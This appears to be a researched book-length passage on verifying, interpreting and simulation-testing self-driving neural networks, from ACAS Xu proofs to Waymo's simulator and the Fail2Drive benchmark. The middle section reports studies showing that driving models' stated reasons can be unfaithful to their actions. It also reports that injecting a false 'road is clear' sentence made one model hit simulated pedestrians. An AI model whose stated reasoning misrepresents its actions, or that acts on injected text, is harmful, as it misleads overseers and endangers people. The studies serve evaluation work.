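Rice's theorem still allows proofs about individual programs. A typical driving network with fixed weights always finishes after a known number of steps, and the number of possible camera images is finite, so a computer could in principle try them all. In practice this would take too much computation, since even comma.ai's small simulator images have 98,304 values each.

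### Proofs about a network for aircraft

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved properties of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its advice originally came from a table of more than two gigabytes. Engineers trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in less than three megabytes.

Each network has five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It has 300 units in six layers and about 13,000 weights. It scores five pieces of advice (no turn needed, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right), and the one with the lowest score is used.

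The inputs have names and units, so the researchers could write the properties as inequalities. They proved for 42 of the networks that "no turn needed" never gets the lowest score when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. For one network, they also proved that it always advises a strong right turn when the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left. Another expected property was false. The network should have either kept advising a weak left turn or advised no turn, but the solver found an input for which it did neither.

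The slowest successful proof took about 50 hours. Katz and colleagues showed that the general problem is NP-complete for networks of this type. Anyone can easily check a counterexample by running the network on it, but no known method can quickly find one or rule one out for every network.

These proofs cover one piece of advice at a time. They do not show that two aircraft will stay apart if the pilots or autopilots follow the advice for a minute.

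### Why exact proofs can need so many cases

ACAS Xu's units use the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Two such units are enough to show why proofs are hard:

```
y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1),   for x from 0 to 2
```

A quick method, interval arithmetic, works out the range of each part separately. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2, and ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1, so their difference must lie between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2.

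The true range is much narrower, from 0 to 1. If x is at most 1, the second unit puts out zero and y equals x, so y lies between 0 and 1. If x is greater than 1, y is x − (x − 1), which is always 1. Interval arithmetic gave a wider range because it does not account for both units receiving the same x. To get −1, the first unit would need x = 0 and the second x = 2.

Suppose safety requires y to stay below 1.5. It does, but the interval bounds are too wide to prove it. Any proof they produce is valid, but they often fail to prove true claims, and the excess width usually grows from layer to layer.

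Splitting the problem into two cases, x up to 1 and x above 1, gave the exact answer. Each further unit that may be on or off can double the number of cases, so *n* units can need up to 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Katz and colleagues' solver made the ACAS Xu proofs possible by splitting a unit into cases only when it could not reach an answer otherwise.

### From aircraft to streets

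Verification tools have improved a great deal since 2017. One of the strongest, α,β-CROWN, uses graphics processors to calculate tighter bounds on a network's output. Such tools can handle some image networks with millions of weights. For these networks they mostly prove local robustness, meaning that the output stays nearly the same when every pixel of one particular image changes by a tiny amount.

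If each of the 98,304 values in a comma.ai image may stay the same or move up or down by one level, such a proof covers 3^98,304 images, a number with almost 47,000 digits. But all of these images look the same to a person, and the proof does not cover the new image that results if the pedestrian takes half a step to the left.

Complete driving networks are also far larger. NVIDIA says its Alpamayo 2 Super driving model has 34 billion parameters, about 2.6 million times as many as one ACAS Xu network. As of 2026, no known proof covers the road behaviour of a complete network of this kind, from camera images to path.

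A second difficulty, which more computing power would not remove, is stating the property to be proved. "If there is a pedestrian ahead, the car brakes" needs a definition of "pedestrian" in terms of pixel values. Nobody can write one, which is why engineers trained a network to recognise pedestrians. They could use a second network as the definition, but the proof would then hold only for people whom that network recognises.

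Proofs are more promising for a planner that receives a list of objects, because "pedestrian 12 metres ahead" is then a numerical input, like those in ACAS Xu. Gigaflow's network also receives positions and speeds as numbers. A proof about such a planner would still depend on the perception system putting the pedestrian on the list. The written rules that check a planner while the car drives depend on this too.

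### Which part of the image mattered

When engineers cannot prove what a network will do, they can still try to explain what it did. A saliency map colours the pixels that most influenced an output. The simplest version measures, for each pixel, how much the output would change if that pixel were slightly brighter.

The two-unit network shows how this can mislead. At x = 1.5, the output is 1 and a small change in x makes no difference, so the map would mark x as irrelevant. Yet if x fell to 0, so would the output. The same can happen when a driving network detects a clearly visible red light. Its score for the light is already so high that a slightly darker shade of red changes nothing, so the map would mark the light as irrelevant.

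In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced trained weights with random ones and compared the saliency maps before and after. With some popular methods the maps hardly changed, so those maps showed the outlines in the image more than what the network had learned. Bojarski and colleagues' test of Nvidia's steering network is more convincing because they moved the highlighted regions and measured the effect on steering.

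Some networks calculate an attention map as part of making a prediction. The map gives each region of the image a share of attention, with the shares adding up to one, and the network uses these shares to combine information from the regions. A large share does not guarantee influence, because later layers may not use the information from that region. In *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, Kim and Canny (2017) therefore tested whether highlighted patches affected the prediction. They trained attention-based steering networks on datasets totalling 16 hours of driving, covered each highlighted patch in turn, and kept only those that had an effect.

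Even a correct map shows only where the important information was. If the map highlights a cyclist, the car may be slowing down for the cyclist or using the bicycle's position to find the edge of the lane.

### Features inside the network

Researchers can also look for concepts among the numbers inside the network. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) explains that examining single units usually works poorly because networks often learn more features than they have units, so one unit responds to several unrelated things.

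A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate them. It describes the units' outputs *x* as a combination of many directions, stored in a table *D*, and uses as few of them as possible:

```
x ≈ D·z,   with most entries of z equal to zero
```

Suppose two units have to represent three things. In this invented example, a red light produces the outputs (1, 0), a cyclist (0, 1) and a lorry (0.7, 0.7). When both units output 0.7, the autoencoder could record this as 0.7 of a red light plus 0.7 of a cyclist, or as one lorry. It records a lorry, because that takes one entry instead of two. This is usually sensible, but it would be wrong if the car was facing a faint red light and a distant cyclist.

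A feature can be active near lorries without the planner using it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to an end-to-end driving model and examines whether the features correspond to the car's motion or to things in the image. It also tests whether changing a feature changes the driving, which matters more to an investigator. The paper notes that earlier driving models produced readable extra outputs or text but did not identify the internal features behind the choice of path.

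### A planner that has to use named concepts

The robotaxi company Motional and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried to make part of a planner readable by design. Their Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) sits in the middle of an existing learned planner. It turns the planner's internal numbers into scores for concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist", and the last part of the planner has to use these scores to choose a path. The car shows the concepts to the person at the wheel as it drives.

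According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million examples of driving scenes, each labelled with several concepts. They also trained it to copy the original planner's decisions. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Motional's Tomov (2026) puts the difference in driving performance at less than 1 per cent.

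The team tested CW-Net in a real car with a safety driver, using an older experimental planner with known gaps. The car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the safety driver assumed the cone was the reason. When the team took the cone away, the car still stopped. CW-Net's display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although no vehicle was there.

In another test the car stopped for a cyclist every time, so the safety driver assumed that the planner was reacting to the cyclist, but the display showed that it wasn't. The planner had chosen a path that would have led to a collision, and a separate emergency system had braked. MIT News writes that the model was not properly configured to detect the cyclist, while Tomov writes that the car detected the cyclist but the planner did not base its decisions on this. In both accounts, the learned planner would not have stopped. After seeing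 the display, the driver became more careful around the cyclist.

In a larger online study, people without special training watched simulations of real situations from Las Vegas. The explanations significantly improved their predictions of what the car would do. Kenny et al. (2024) believe they were the first to show that explainable deep learning can be understandable and useful in a real self-driving car.

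The team calls the explanations "causally faithful" because the final decision depends on the concept scores. This is an advantage over openpilot's lane lines, which the driving policy does not use. The display shows that the planner acted on the concept of a stopped vehicle, but it does not explain why CW-Net scored that concept highly when no stopped vehicle was there. That reason is still in the weights. The explanation also applies only to the planner with CW-Net inside it, and the original planner may reach nearly the same path in another way.

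The Rundown AI's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* points out that the concept scores can also be wrong. The article also reports that the researchers call CW-Net a proof of concept, tested in few scenarios with one type of planner, and that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities on the display. A driver with two seconds to react may not have that time, unlike an engineer reviewing a recording.

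### Alpamayo writes a reason before it plans a path

Nvidia's Alpamayo models give their reasons in sentences, such as "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side". They are vision-language-action models, which combine image recognition, text and driving in one system. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes how an Alpamayo model gets from images to a path:

1. A language model receives images from several cameras, the car's recent motion and a written instruction.
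2. It writes a short "chain of causation", which links a driving decision to its causes.
3. A second network, the action expert, starts from random noise and turns it into a path. At every layer, it can draw on the language model's stored calculations for the images, the motion, the instruction and the finished sentence.

Engineers train the language model to reproduce reference sentences. They train the action expert on mixtures of noise and recorded driving:

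```
mixture = (1 − t) × noise + t × recorded action
target  = recorded action − noise
```

Suppose the recorded action is −2 (braking) and the noise is 1. Halfway, at *t* = 0.5, the mixture is −0.5, and the network should output −3, the change from the noise to the action. When the car drives, the network starts with a noise value such as 1 and changes it in small steps. Ten steps of −0.3 bring it to −2.

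The written reason can therefore influence the path, but this calculation doesn't guarantee that it will. The action expert can get the same information about the truck directly from the images.

Nvidia's researchers tried to make a model's stated reasons match its driving more closely. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes training a model on examples in which software and people had written down the causes of driving decisions, then using reinforcement learning to reward reasons consistent with the driving. According to a research group at KAIST, a South Korean university, the released R1 model was not trained with reinforcement learning, but its successor, Alpamayo 1.5, was.

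The newest version, Alpamayo 2 Super, is about three times as large as those two. NVIDIA lists five outputs for each situation, including the path, the reason and a short label such as "yield". The company tested it in open loop on 1,434 difficult recordings. The best of six proposed paths for each recording was on average 0.911 metres from the human driver's path over 6.4 seconds. This distance does not show whether the stated reason influenced the model's choice of path.

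### Changing the reason and watching the path

A driving model's stated reason can match its action without causing it. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of driving models that reason in text, notes that some produce the text and the path from the same image features, so the text may only explain the action afterwards. The survey suggests testing whether the reasoning affects the path. If it does, removing an important object from the reasoning should change the path predictably, while changing irrelevant words should not.

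The KAIST group ran tests of this kind. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, kept the images the same, edited the model's own reason and measured how far the path moved. Any new wording might disturb a network a little, so they also had a language model rephrase each reason without changing its meaning, and subtracted that effect:

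```
effect of an edit = shift after the edit − shift after rephrasing
```

For comparison, they blanked the cameras. The table gives the average shift along the path in metres.

| Model and recordings | Reason deleted | Decision in the reason changed | Cameras blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.196 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | −0.018 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.261 | 2.58 |
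| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.483 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.639 | 3.28 |

Changing "nudge left" to "nudge right" had no more effect on ORION than rephrasing the sentence. Removing the reason affected AutoVLA more than replacing it with a wrong one. Changing the meaning did affect Alpamayo 1.5, but only about a fifth as much as blanking the cameras. Manalu and colleagues call this effect weak, but it would still matter on the road, because the wrong decision moved the end of the path by 2.1 metres more than rephrasing did, more than the width of most cars.

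The researchers also edited the images to remove the object named in the reason, along with its shadow and reflections, and ran each model again. None of the new reasons implied that the missing object was still there, but the planned paths did not always match the new reasons. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck removed, it wrote that it would nudge left because of another vehicle, but planned almost the same path.

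In unedited scenes, Alpamayo 1.5 ended up on the side it had named in 71 of 155 cases, about as often as expected by chance. AutoVLA did so in 187 of 202 cases on DriveLM. This comparison may be unfair to Alpamayo. A car that nudges right within its lane on a left-hand bend still ends up to the left of its original heading, and a test based only on the end point would count that as a contradiction. AutoVLA's left and right paths ended about seven metres apart, which suggests that many were turns at junctions, where the direction is obvious.

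AutoVLA's high agreement also doesn't show that its reasons steer the car. ORION is a clearer example. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study from Uber's autonomous-vehicle research group, tested ORION in the CARLA simulator and found that its stated intention was compatible with its action in 74 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the scene and distance. The researchers then took a text ORION had written before braking and inserted it when the road was empty. The planned distance over three seconds fell by 0.437 metres on average. It fell by 0.429 metres when they shuffled the words into nonsense, and by 0.846 metres when they replaced the whole text with the word "depicts" repeated. ORION's planner had evidently learned to react to certain words, whatever they meant in context.

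Alpamayo 1.5 behaved very differently in the same study. On an empty road, inserting a sentence about a car ahead made it brake, and after 5.9 seconds it had travelled 20.1 metres less than it did without the sentence. To check the method, Nguyen and colleagues also reinserted each model's own text unchanged, and the planned path stayed the same. Alpamayo 1.5 reacted three to five times as strongly as Alpamayo-R1, which fits Nvidia's aim of using reinforcement learning to strengthen the link between the text and the planned path.

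Alpamayo 1.5's stated intention nevertheless matched its action less often than ORION's did. When it approached a stopped car in its lane, the match rate fell to 13 per cent, partly because its own car had already slowed to a crawl while the stated intention was still to slow down. An auditor who only compared texts with actions would have wrongly trusted ORION over Alpamayo 1.5.

### Three different answers for one model

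*CausalDriveBench* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about Alpamayo 1.5. For the same scene, the researchers inserted reasons that called for emergency braking, turning or hard acceleration, and the paths were nearly identical. They found that the reason had no measurable influence in any configuration and called the text "functionally decorative".

The test images may explain part of the disagreement. Nvidia trained Alpamayo on recordings of real roads, and CARLA's images look different. If the model understands them less well, it may rely more on the text, so Nguyen and colleagues describe their effects as upper limits. Manalu and colleagues used real recordings and got a result in between. The way researchers insert the text may matter too. *CausalDriveBench* concludes that the models produce the reason alongside the path, whereas *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* describes a design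 in which the reason comes first and the action expert can use it. Most likely, Alpamayo 1.5's reasons have some influence on its path, but the cameras and the car's recent motion usually have much more.

*GridDriver* (2026), a study of another planner that uses language, also found that changing the text influenced the plan. The remaining problems it lists include the consistency of the reasoning and its connection to what the cameras show.

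A stronger link between reasoning and action is not always safer. Nguyen and colleagues placed an obstacle in a simulated road and repeatedly inserted the false sentence that the road was clear. Without that sentence, Alpamayo 1.5 stopped for every obstacle. With it, the model hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four, though it still stopped every time for a car that filled the lane.

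The model can also write such false reasons itself. On an empty suburban road, it got stuck in all four trials while writing about speed bumps and animals that did not exist. When the researchers inserted a sentence telling it to accelerate, it finished the route every time. The stated reason probably helped cause the behaviour here, so reading it would have helped an engineer find the fault. A planner that ignored its own text would have avoided this error, but its text would not have explained its behaviour.

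Engineers can study this without letting the model control a vehicle. The Swedish company Einride plans to run Alpamayo in its self-driving trucks in shadow mode first, comparing its decisions with those of Einride's own software and a human driver, according to CNA's *Einride expands Nvidia partnership to deploy AI reasoning model for self-driving trucks*. A live road evaluation is due in the second half of 2027. Using recordings from the shadow runs, engineers could edit the model's reasons and see how its planned paths change on the roads where the trucks will drive.

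## Waymo's simulator: testing behaviour before the road

When engineers cannot tell from the weights what a car will do, they can run the software through thousands of scenes and watch it drive. Waymo does much of this in simulation. Its scoring program examines the millions of miles the cars drive on real roads each week and, Waymo reports, tens of billions of simulated miles. The company also trains its driving software in the simulator using rewards and penalties, as in Gigaflow.

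### From a recorded scene to a verdict

A simulated test of a new software version goes through six steps:

1. **Scene.** Engineers take a scene from a road recording, a test track or a crash report, or make one up.
2. **Reconstruction.** The simulator recreates the road, the other road users and what the car's sensors would pick up.
3. **Driving.** The new version receives these sensor readings and drives a simulated car.
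4. **Reaction.** The other road users respond to what that car does.
5. **Scoring.** Programs check for collisions, broken traffic laws and uncomfortable driving.
6. **Comparison.** Engineers compare the scores with those of the previous version in the same scenes.

In step 3, a data centre may finish a calculation sooner than the computer in the car, which would make the simulated car brake earlier than the real one. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo's simulator slows each program to a running time that the program exceeds in only 5 per cent of its runs on the road.

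### One cut-in, replayed and simulated

Step 4 is the hardest. The easier alternative is log replay, in which the new version controls its own car but all other road users repeat their recorded movements. Waymo compares this to stepping into a video replay, where the traffic moves but doesn't react to what the car does.

Suppose a Waymo car was travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) with a van 20 metres behind when another car cut in ahead. The old software braked at 2 m/s² for two seconds, slowing the car to 21 metres per second, and the van slowed with it. In the replay, the new software brakes twice as hard and slows the car to 17 metres per second in the same time. The car is then four metres further back than it was with the old software, so the gap to the van is 16 metres. The replayed van still travels at 21 metres per second, so it closes the gap at 4 metres per second and hits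 the car four seconds later.

A real driver would probably have seen the brake lights. If the van's driver also brakes at 4 m/s² down to 17 metres per second, but starts τ seconds after the car does, the final gap is 20 − 8τ metres:

| Van in the simulation | Final gap | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the recording | – | Collision |
| Reacts after 1 second | 12 m | No collision |
| Reacts after 2 seconds | 4 m | Near miss |
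| Reacts after 3 seconds | – | Collision |

Replay can also make a new version look better than it is. If the new version leaves a longer gap in front, no driver in the recording moves into it, but on a real motorway a second driver might cut in and force the car to brake again.

In reactive traffic, the van responds to the test car, but the test result now depends on how the simulated driver behaves. Engineers can set the driver's reaction time by hand or train a network on recordings of real drivers. Rahmani and colleagues say such models should stay realistic when the test car does something it did not do in the recording, and remain stable over long scenes. Realism in that situation is hard to check because the recording shows only what the driver did when the old version braked gently.

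### The Waymo World Model

The simulated sensors need to react too, because a car that leaves its recorded path would view the street from positions where no camera has been. Waymo's *Simulation City* (2021) introduced a simulator that the company used to validate new software and prepare for rare events. In February, Waymo (2026) announced the Waymo World Model, a network that generates driving scenes as camera images and lidar readings. Waymo adapted it from Genie 3, which the AI laboratory Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied collection of videos.

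Engineers can control the World Model in three ways. They can feed in different driving actions, for example to test whether the car could safely have gone ahead instead of giving way. They can change the layout, including roads, traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users. They can also describe what they want in words, for example snow, dusk or an entirely new scene. Waymo's published examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, an elephant and a pedestrian dressed as a Tyrannosaurus rex.

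Simulators that rebuild a scene from recorded images, such as HUGSIM, show visible flaws when the car strays far from the original route. The World Model fills in the missing views. This improves the images but weakens the test, because the network has to generate things that were never recorded, such as what stood behind a parked lorry. Waymo can also convert ordinary dashcam videos into simulations, which it considers the most faithful because they start from real footage. But a dashcam has no lidar, so the network still has to generate the lidar readings.

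Quality is harder to maintain in long scenes, and Waymo uses a more efficient variant for them. The announcement gives no figures for accuracy, such as how closely the generated lidar readings match real ones or how often the driving software makes the same decision with both. It also does not mention simulating radar, which Waymo's cars carry. According to Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026), Waymo bases its claim to the "highest level of realism to date" on internal benchmarks.

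### The Waymo Critic

Nobody could watch billions of simulated miles, so Waymo trained a set of networks, the Critic, to score the driving. Large versions learn to analyse driving behaviour and then train smaller ones that are efficient enough to run on huge numbers of recordings. The Critic checks for unsafe or illegal driving, as well as jerky turns and uncomfortable braking.

According to Waymo, its Critic flags poor driving on the road, and the company generates better alternatives as training data. The retrained version of the software then drives in the simulator, where the Critic checks whether the fix worked.

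Some of this scoring needs no learned judgement. A simulator has the exact position of every object, so a short geometric calculation can show whether two cars touched. Whether a car gave way properly is much harder to calculate, as the Tartu researchers found when they tried to write a reward for it. Waymo has not published how often the Critic misses a fault or raises a false alarm.

### Fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona

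Waymo published more detail about two older sets of tests. In the first, described in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021), researchers ran the company's software in simulations of fatal crashes from Chandler, a Phoenix suburb where Waymo operates. They identified all 107 fatal crashes there between 2008 and 2017 and obtained usable records for 91. An engineering firm that did not know the purpose of the work reconstructed the crashes. The researchers excluded crashes that involved motorcycles or lorries, or that happened on roads with limits above 45 mph (72 km/h) or in places without a suitable map, which left 72.

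In each simulation, Waymo's software replaced one driver. In 52 simulations it replaced the "initiator", whose unexpected move started the crash, and in 39 it replaced the "responder", who had to react.

Replacing the human driver with Waymo's software would often have prevented the crash just by changing the timing. If the human had been speeding, a car keeping to the limit would reach the junction later and miss the other vehicle. The researchers therefore adjusted the starting position so that the two vehicles would still collide if neither reacted. The other road user kept going without braking or swerving, as in log replay. This was usually a harder test than reality, because drivers often try to avoid a crash at the last moment. The team ran every simulation five times and counted the worst result.

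| Role of Waymo's software | Simulations | Avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

In the three unchanged cases, another vehicle hit the car from behind. In one of the four less severe cases, the impact speed fell from 51 to 29 mph (82 to 47 km/h) and the estimated risk of serious injury fell from 29 to 12 per cent.

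The perfect initiator score is less impressive than it looks. Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) explains that the software avoided these crashes by driving competently and obeying the rules, where, for example, the original driver had sped through a red light. Any system that reliably stops at red lights and stays in its lane would avoid many of the same crashes. The test shows little about mistakes that only software makes, such as driving around a school bus because the bus seems about to pull out. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also acknowledge that their simulations mostly lacked other traffic and modelled the sensors at their average performance.

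The responder results are more informative. In 20 of the 32 avoided crashes, the car never had to brake or swerve hard, often because it had slowed down early. The reconstructions were based on police records, though, and some of the crashes were avoided so narrowly that a small error in a speed or position could have changed the outcome.

### An attentive driver as the yardstick

A driver in a fatal crash may have been drunk or looking at a phone, and so be easy to outperform. Waymo therefore built NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), a model of a sober driver who never looks away from the danger, which no real person manages all the time. *Collision avoidance effectiveness of an automated driving system*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, compares this model with Waymo's software in the 16 Chandler conflicts that called for an emergency response. The software prevented 12 of the crashes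 and the model prevented 10. The software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93 per cent and the model by 84 per cent.

The model's reaction time follows a simple formula:

```
reaction time = a + b × time the surprise takes to unfold
```

Suppose *a* is 0.4 seconds, *b* is 0.8 and a pedestrian takes 0.5 seconds to step out (invented values). The model driver reacts after 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8 seconds. At 12 metres per second, the car travels 9.6 metres in that time and another 9 while braking at 8 m/s², so it stops after 18.6 metres. If *a* is 0.2 seconds instead, it stops after 16.2 metres. If the pedestrian is 17 metres away, only the first driver hits them. Waymo sets a lower *a* for pedestrians and cyclists than for vehicles, which makes the test stricter. Anyone given *a* and *b* could check the standard the car has to meet, even though the car's own reactions depend on millions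 of weights.

Before starting driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix, Waymo tested its software against this standard in more than 13,000 scenes, 48 per cent of which involved a pedestrian or cyclist. Waymo (2022) explains that staff staged many of the scenes safely on a test track, then changed speeds and positions in the simulator until a crash became likely. Kusano and colleagues sorted the scenes into 35 groups, such as vehicles cutting across the car's path. To pass, Waymo's software had to have no more collisions and no more serious-injury events than the model driver in every group, which it did.

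The groups prevent good results with cyclists, for example, from hiding poor results with turning lorries. But Waymo does not weight the scenes by how often they occur, so the result is not a crash rate. The tests also leave out what happens if a hard stop surprises someone outside the original conflict, such as the driver of the van behind in the cut-in, because Waymo would have had to estimate how that person reacts.

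Simulation scores can be hard to interpret. In one group of scenes with pedestrians crossing, a new release had more simulated collisions than the previous one. The older version had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the new one braked earlier and harder. Waymo judged the new behaviour more cautious and kept it. The model driver also did worse with the new release, because it starts from wherever the tested software has put the car. Waymo's car had only one more collision than the model. Comparing the car only with the model can therefore hide a decline, so a comparison with the previous version is needed too.

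Kusano and colleagues also checked whether the collection was complete by reviewing 419 simulated collisions based on moments when a safety driver had taken over on the road. Of these, 106 (25 per cent) were of a kind the collection did not cover, and nearly half of those 106 involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unusual ways. Waymo added new scenes, but the same check in another city might find different gaps.

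Both sets of results describe software that Waymo has since replaced many times. The company now relies more on generated sensor data. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, published in June 2025, describes twelve acceptance criteria for major changes, including software updates that affect safety. Two months later, Waymo released the software version that it blamed for its cars driving past school buses. Presumably the tests contained no scene that revealed the fault, or the scoring did not treat it as serious.

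### Searching for rare failures

A fixed collection of scenes makes it easy to compare versions, but it can only reveal failures in scenes somebody thought to include. Random simulated traffic covers more situations, but testing with it is slow because dangerous events are rare. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained the surrounding cars to create dangerous situations much more often than real drivers do, then adjusted the results to account for the added danger.

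The correction is a standard statistical method called importance sampling:

```
estimated crash rate = average of [ crash (1 or 0) × p / q ]
```

Here *p* is the probability of the other driver's action in normal traffic and *q* is its probability in the test. Suppose one neighbouring driver in 10,000 cuts in dangerously, and the tested car crashes in a fifth of these cases. In normal traffic, engineers would have to simulate 50,000 encounters to expect one crash. If they make the neighbour cut in once in ten encounters, 1,000 encounters produce about 100 cut-ins and 20 crashes. Each crash counts as *p*/*q* = 0.0001 / 0.1 = 0.001 of a crash, so the estimate is 20 × 0.001 / 1,000, or one crash in 50,000 encounters, which is the correct rate for normal traffic and takes far fewer simulations to find.

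In training, Feng's team removed long stretches when nothing critical happens and kept the moments that call for action. Mcity, the University of Michigan's vehicle-testing centre, gives the example of a driver running a red light. Testing became 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. The team also used the method on test tracks, with a real automated car surrounded by virtual traffic.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) explains how a later version of this approach chooses *q*. The method selects the one vehicle that matters most and leaves the others driving normally. The selected vehicle's behaviour is a mixture of normal driving and the manoeuvres that a simplified model rates as most dangerous. Keeping some normal driving in the mixture limits the effect of errors in the model's danger ratings.

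The corrected estimate is unbiased only if the model of normal traffic is accurate. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the model assumes, the true crash rate in the example is twice the estimate, however many simulations the engineers run. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) therefore compares the simulated traffic with real data, including the statistics of safety-critical events.

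Other researchers look for failures without estimating how common they are. *VP-AutoTest* (2025) describes a platform that mixes real and virtual vehicles and makes the surrounding traffic more aggressive when the tested car copes well. Such a search can end up with traffic so hostile that no driver could escape it. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) limits this with a penalty for straying from normal traffic. In simplified form, the search looks for the highest value of

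```
danger − β × distance from normal traffic
```

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Forcing a manoeuvre that normally happens once in 100 encounters gives a distance of ln 100, or 4.6, and forcing one that happens once in 10,000 gives 9.2. If two manoeuvres are equally dangerous, the search favours the more common one, which is also more useful to fix.

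Kusano and colleagues point out that in any search that adapts to the tested car, each version faces different scenes, so engineers cannot compare the scores directly. Waymo therefore kept its fixed collection and looked for unknown failures in other ways, such as rerunning old road recordings with new software.

### When the judge is learned too

Shuo Feng, quoted by Tsinghua University, called the 2023 method "AI against AI". Koopman used similar words as a criticism, telling Axios, "You have AI talking to AI. Where's the ground truth?" Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University and former safety adviser to NHTSA, objected to using simulated data both to build and to validate world models.

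The objection applies especially to Waymo. The company writes that its driving software, its simulator and its Critic all come from one network, the Waymo Foundation Model. Waymo argues that without a good Critic the driving software would risk "grading its own homework", but a critic built from the same network may have learned the same mistakes. If the network had learned only one pattern of flashing lights on school buses, the simulator would draw that pattern, the driving software would stop for it and the Critic would rate the stop as correct. A bus in Austin with a different pattern would then cause a failure that no amount of simulation would have revealed.

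Waymo has not published how different the three have become after their separate training, so outsiders cannot estimate this risk. Real driving provides an outside check. Waymo writes that no amount of simulation can replace driverless experience on the road, and it answered the critics in Axios by pointing to its crash record. But this check works only once the software is in traffic, and it catches only faults that somebody notices.

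### Measuring the gap between simulation and road

A developer can measure part of the gap between simulation and reality by running the same software through the same scene twice, once in simulation and once with a real car. Waymo repeats about 70 scenes on a test track before each start of driverless service, with soft dummies that the car can hit safely. It requires at least as many collisions in simulation as on the track. In most scenes, the simulated car must also stay level with or ahead of the real one, which means it does not slow down sooner.

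Both requirements are meant to make the simulator overstate danger rather than understate it. The first compares only the total number of collisions, so a simulator that produced three collisions would pass even if the real car hit the dummy in three other scenes. Since the dummies represent pedestrians and cyclists, the comparison does not test conflicts with other vehicles, which make up 52 per cent of the collection.

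Waymo also measured how much the simulator's results vary between runs of the same software. They can vary because programs in the simulated car may receive messages in a slightly different order each time. Across about ten runs, the collision score for a group of scenes almost always changed by no more than 1.5 per cent of the scenes in the group. This shows that the results are repeatable, but they could still be wrong in the same way every time.

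Waabi, a Canadian developer of self-driving vehicles, also compares paired runs and reports a realism score of 99.7 per cent. Its founder, Raquel Urtasun, told Axios that regulators should not rely on simulated driving tests until the simulator has been proven realistic. The score is the company's own, and a high average could still hide a large gap between simulation and reality in rare scenes, where the simulator matters most.

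### Elephants and painted walls

*Why Researchers Are Making Self-Driving Cars Run Over Elephants* (Prada, April 2026) reports on a test in which driving software encountered an elephant crossing the street and a wall painted to look like more road. The study behind the report tested research models in the CARLA simulator, not commercial cars. For *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) built the 100 pairs of routes on which Patiño Idarraga and colleagues later tried their safety guard. The routes in each pair share the same location and traffic and differ in one thing, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian.

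On the changed routes, the success rates of seven learned models fell by an average of 22.8 per cent in relative terms. The rate for SimLingo, a model that reads camera images and can describe its driving in words, fell from 79.3 to 55.0 per cent, a relative fall of 30.6 per cent.

Some small changes had drastic effects. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and combine the success rate with a driving score that penalises infractions.

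| Change | Model | Familiar scene | Changed scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall across the road, usually with a picture of a road on it | The four best models | About 100 | 0 |
| Cones removed from roadworks, large warning sign left | PlanT 2.0 | 100 | 0 |
| Warning sign removed from roadworks | TransFuser++ | 33 | 0 |
| Pedestrians walking along the lane | SimLingo | 98.5 | 19.7 |

PlanT 2.0 receives the exact positions of objects from the simulator, so perception errors cannot explain its failure at the roadworks. It had learned to change lanes in response to cones rather than a blocked road. TransFuser++ drove into the wall even though its lidar measures a solid surface there regardless of the picture on it. SimLingo often described a car or cyclist to follow when only pedestrians were ahead, and it collided in 87 per cent of those scenes.

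Animals were not the worst problem. In the group of scenes that includes them, where the car only has to slow down or stop, the combined score of the four best models fell by an average of just 7.2 per cent. Two of the models detected animals with long, human-like legs, such as deer and zebras, more readily than pigs or crocodiles.

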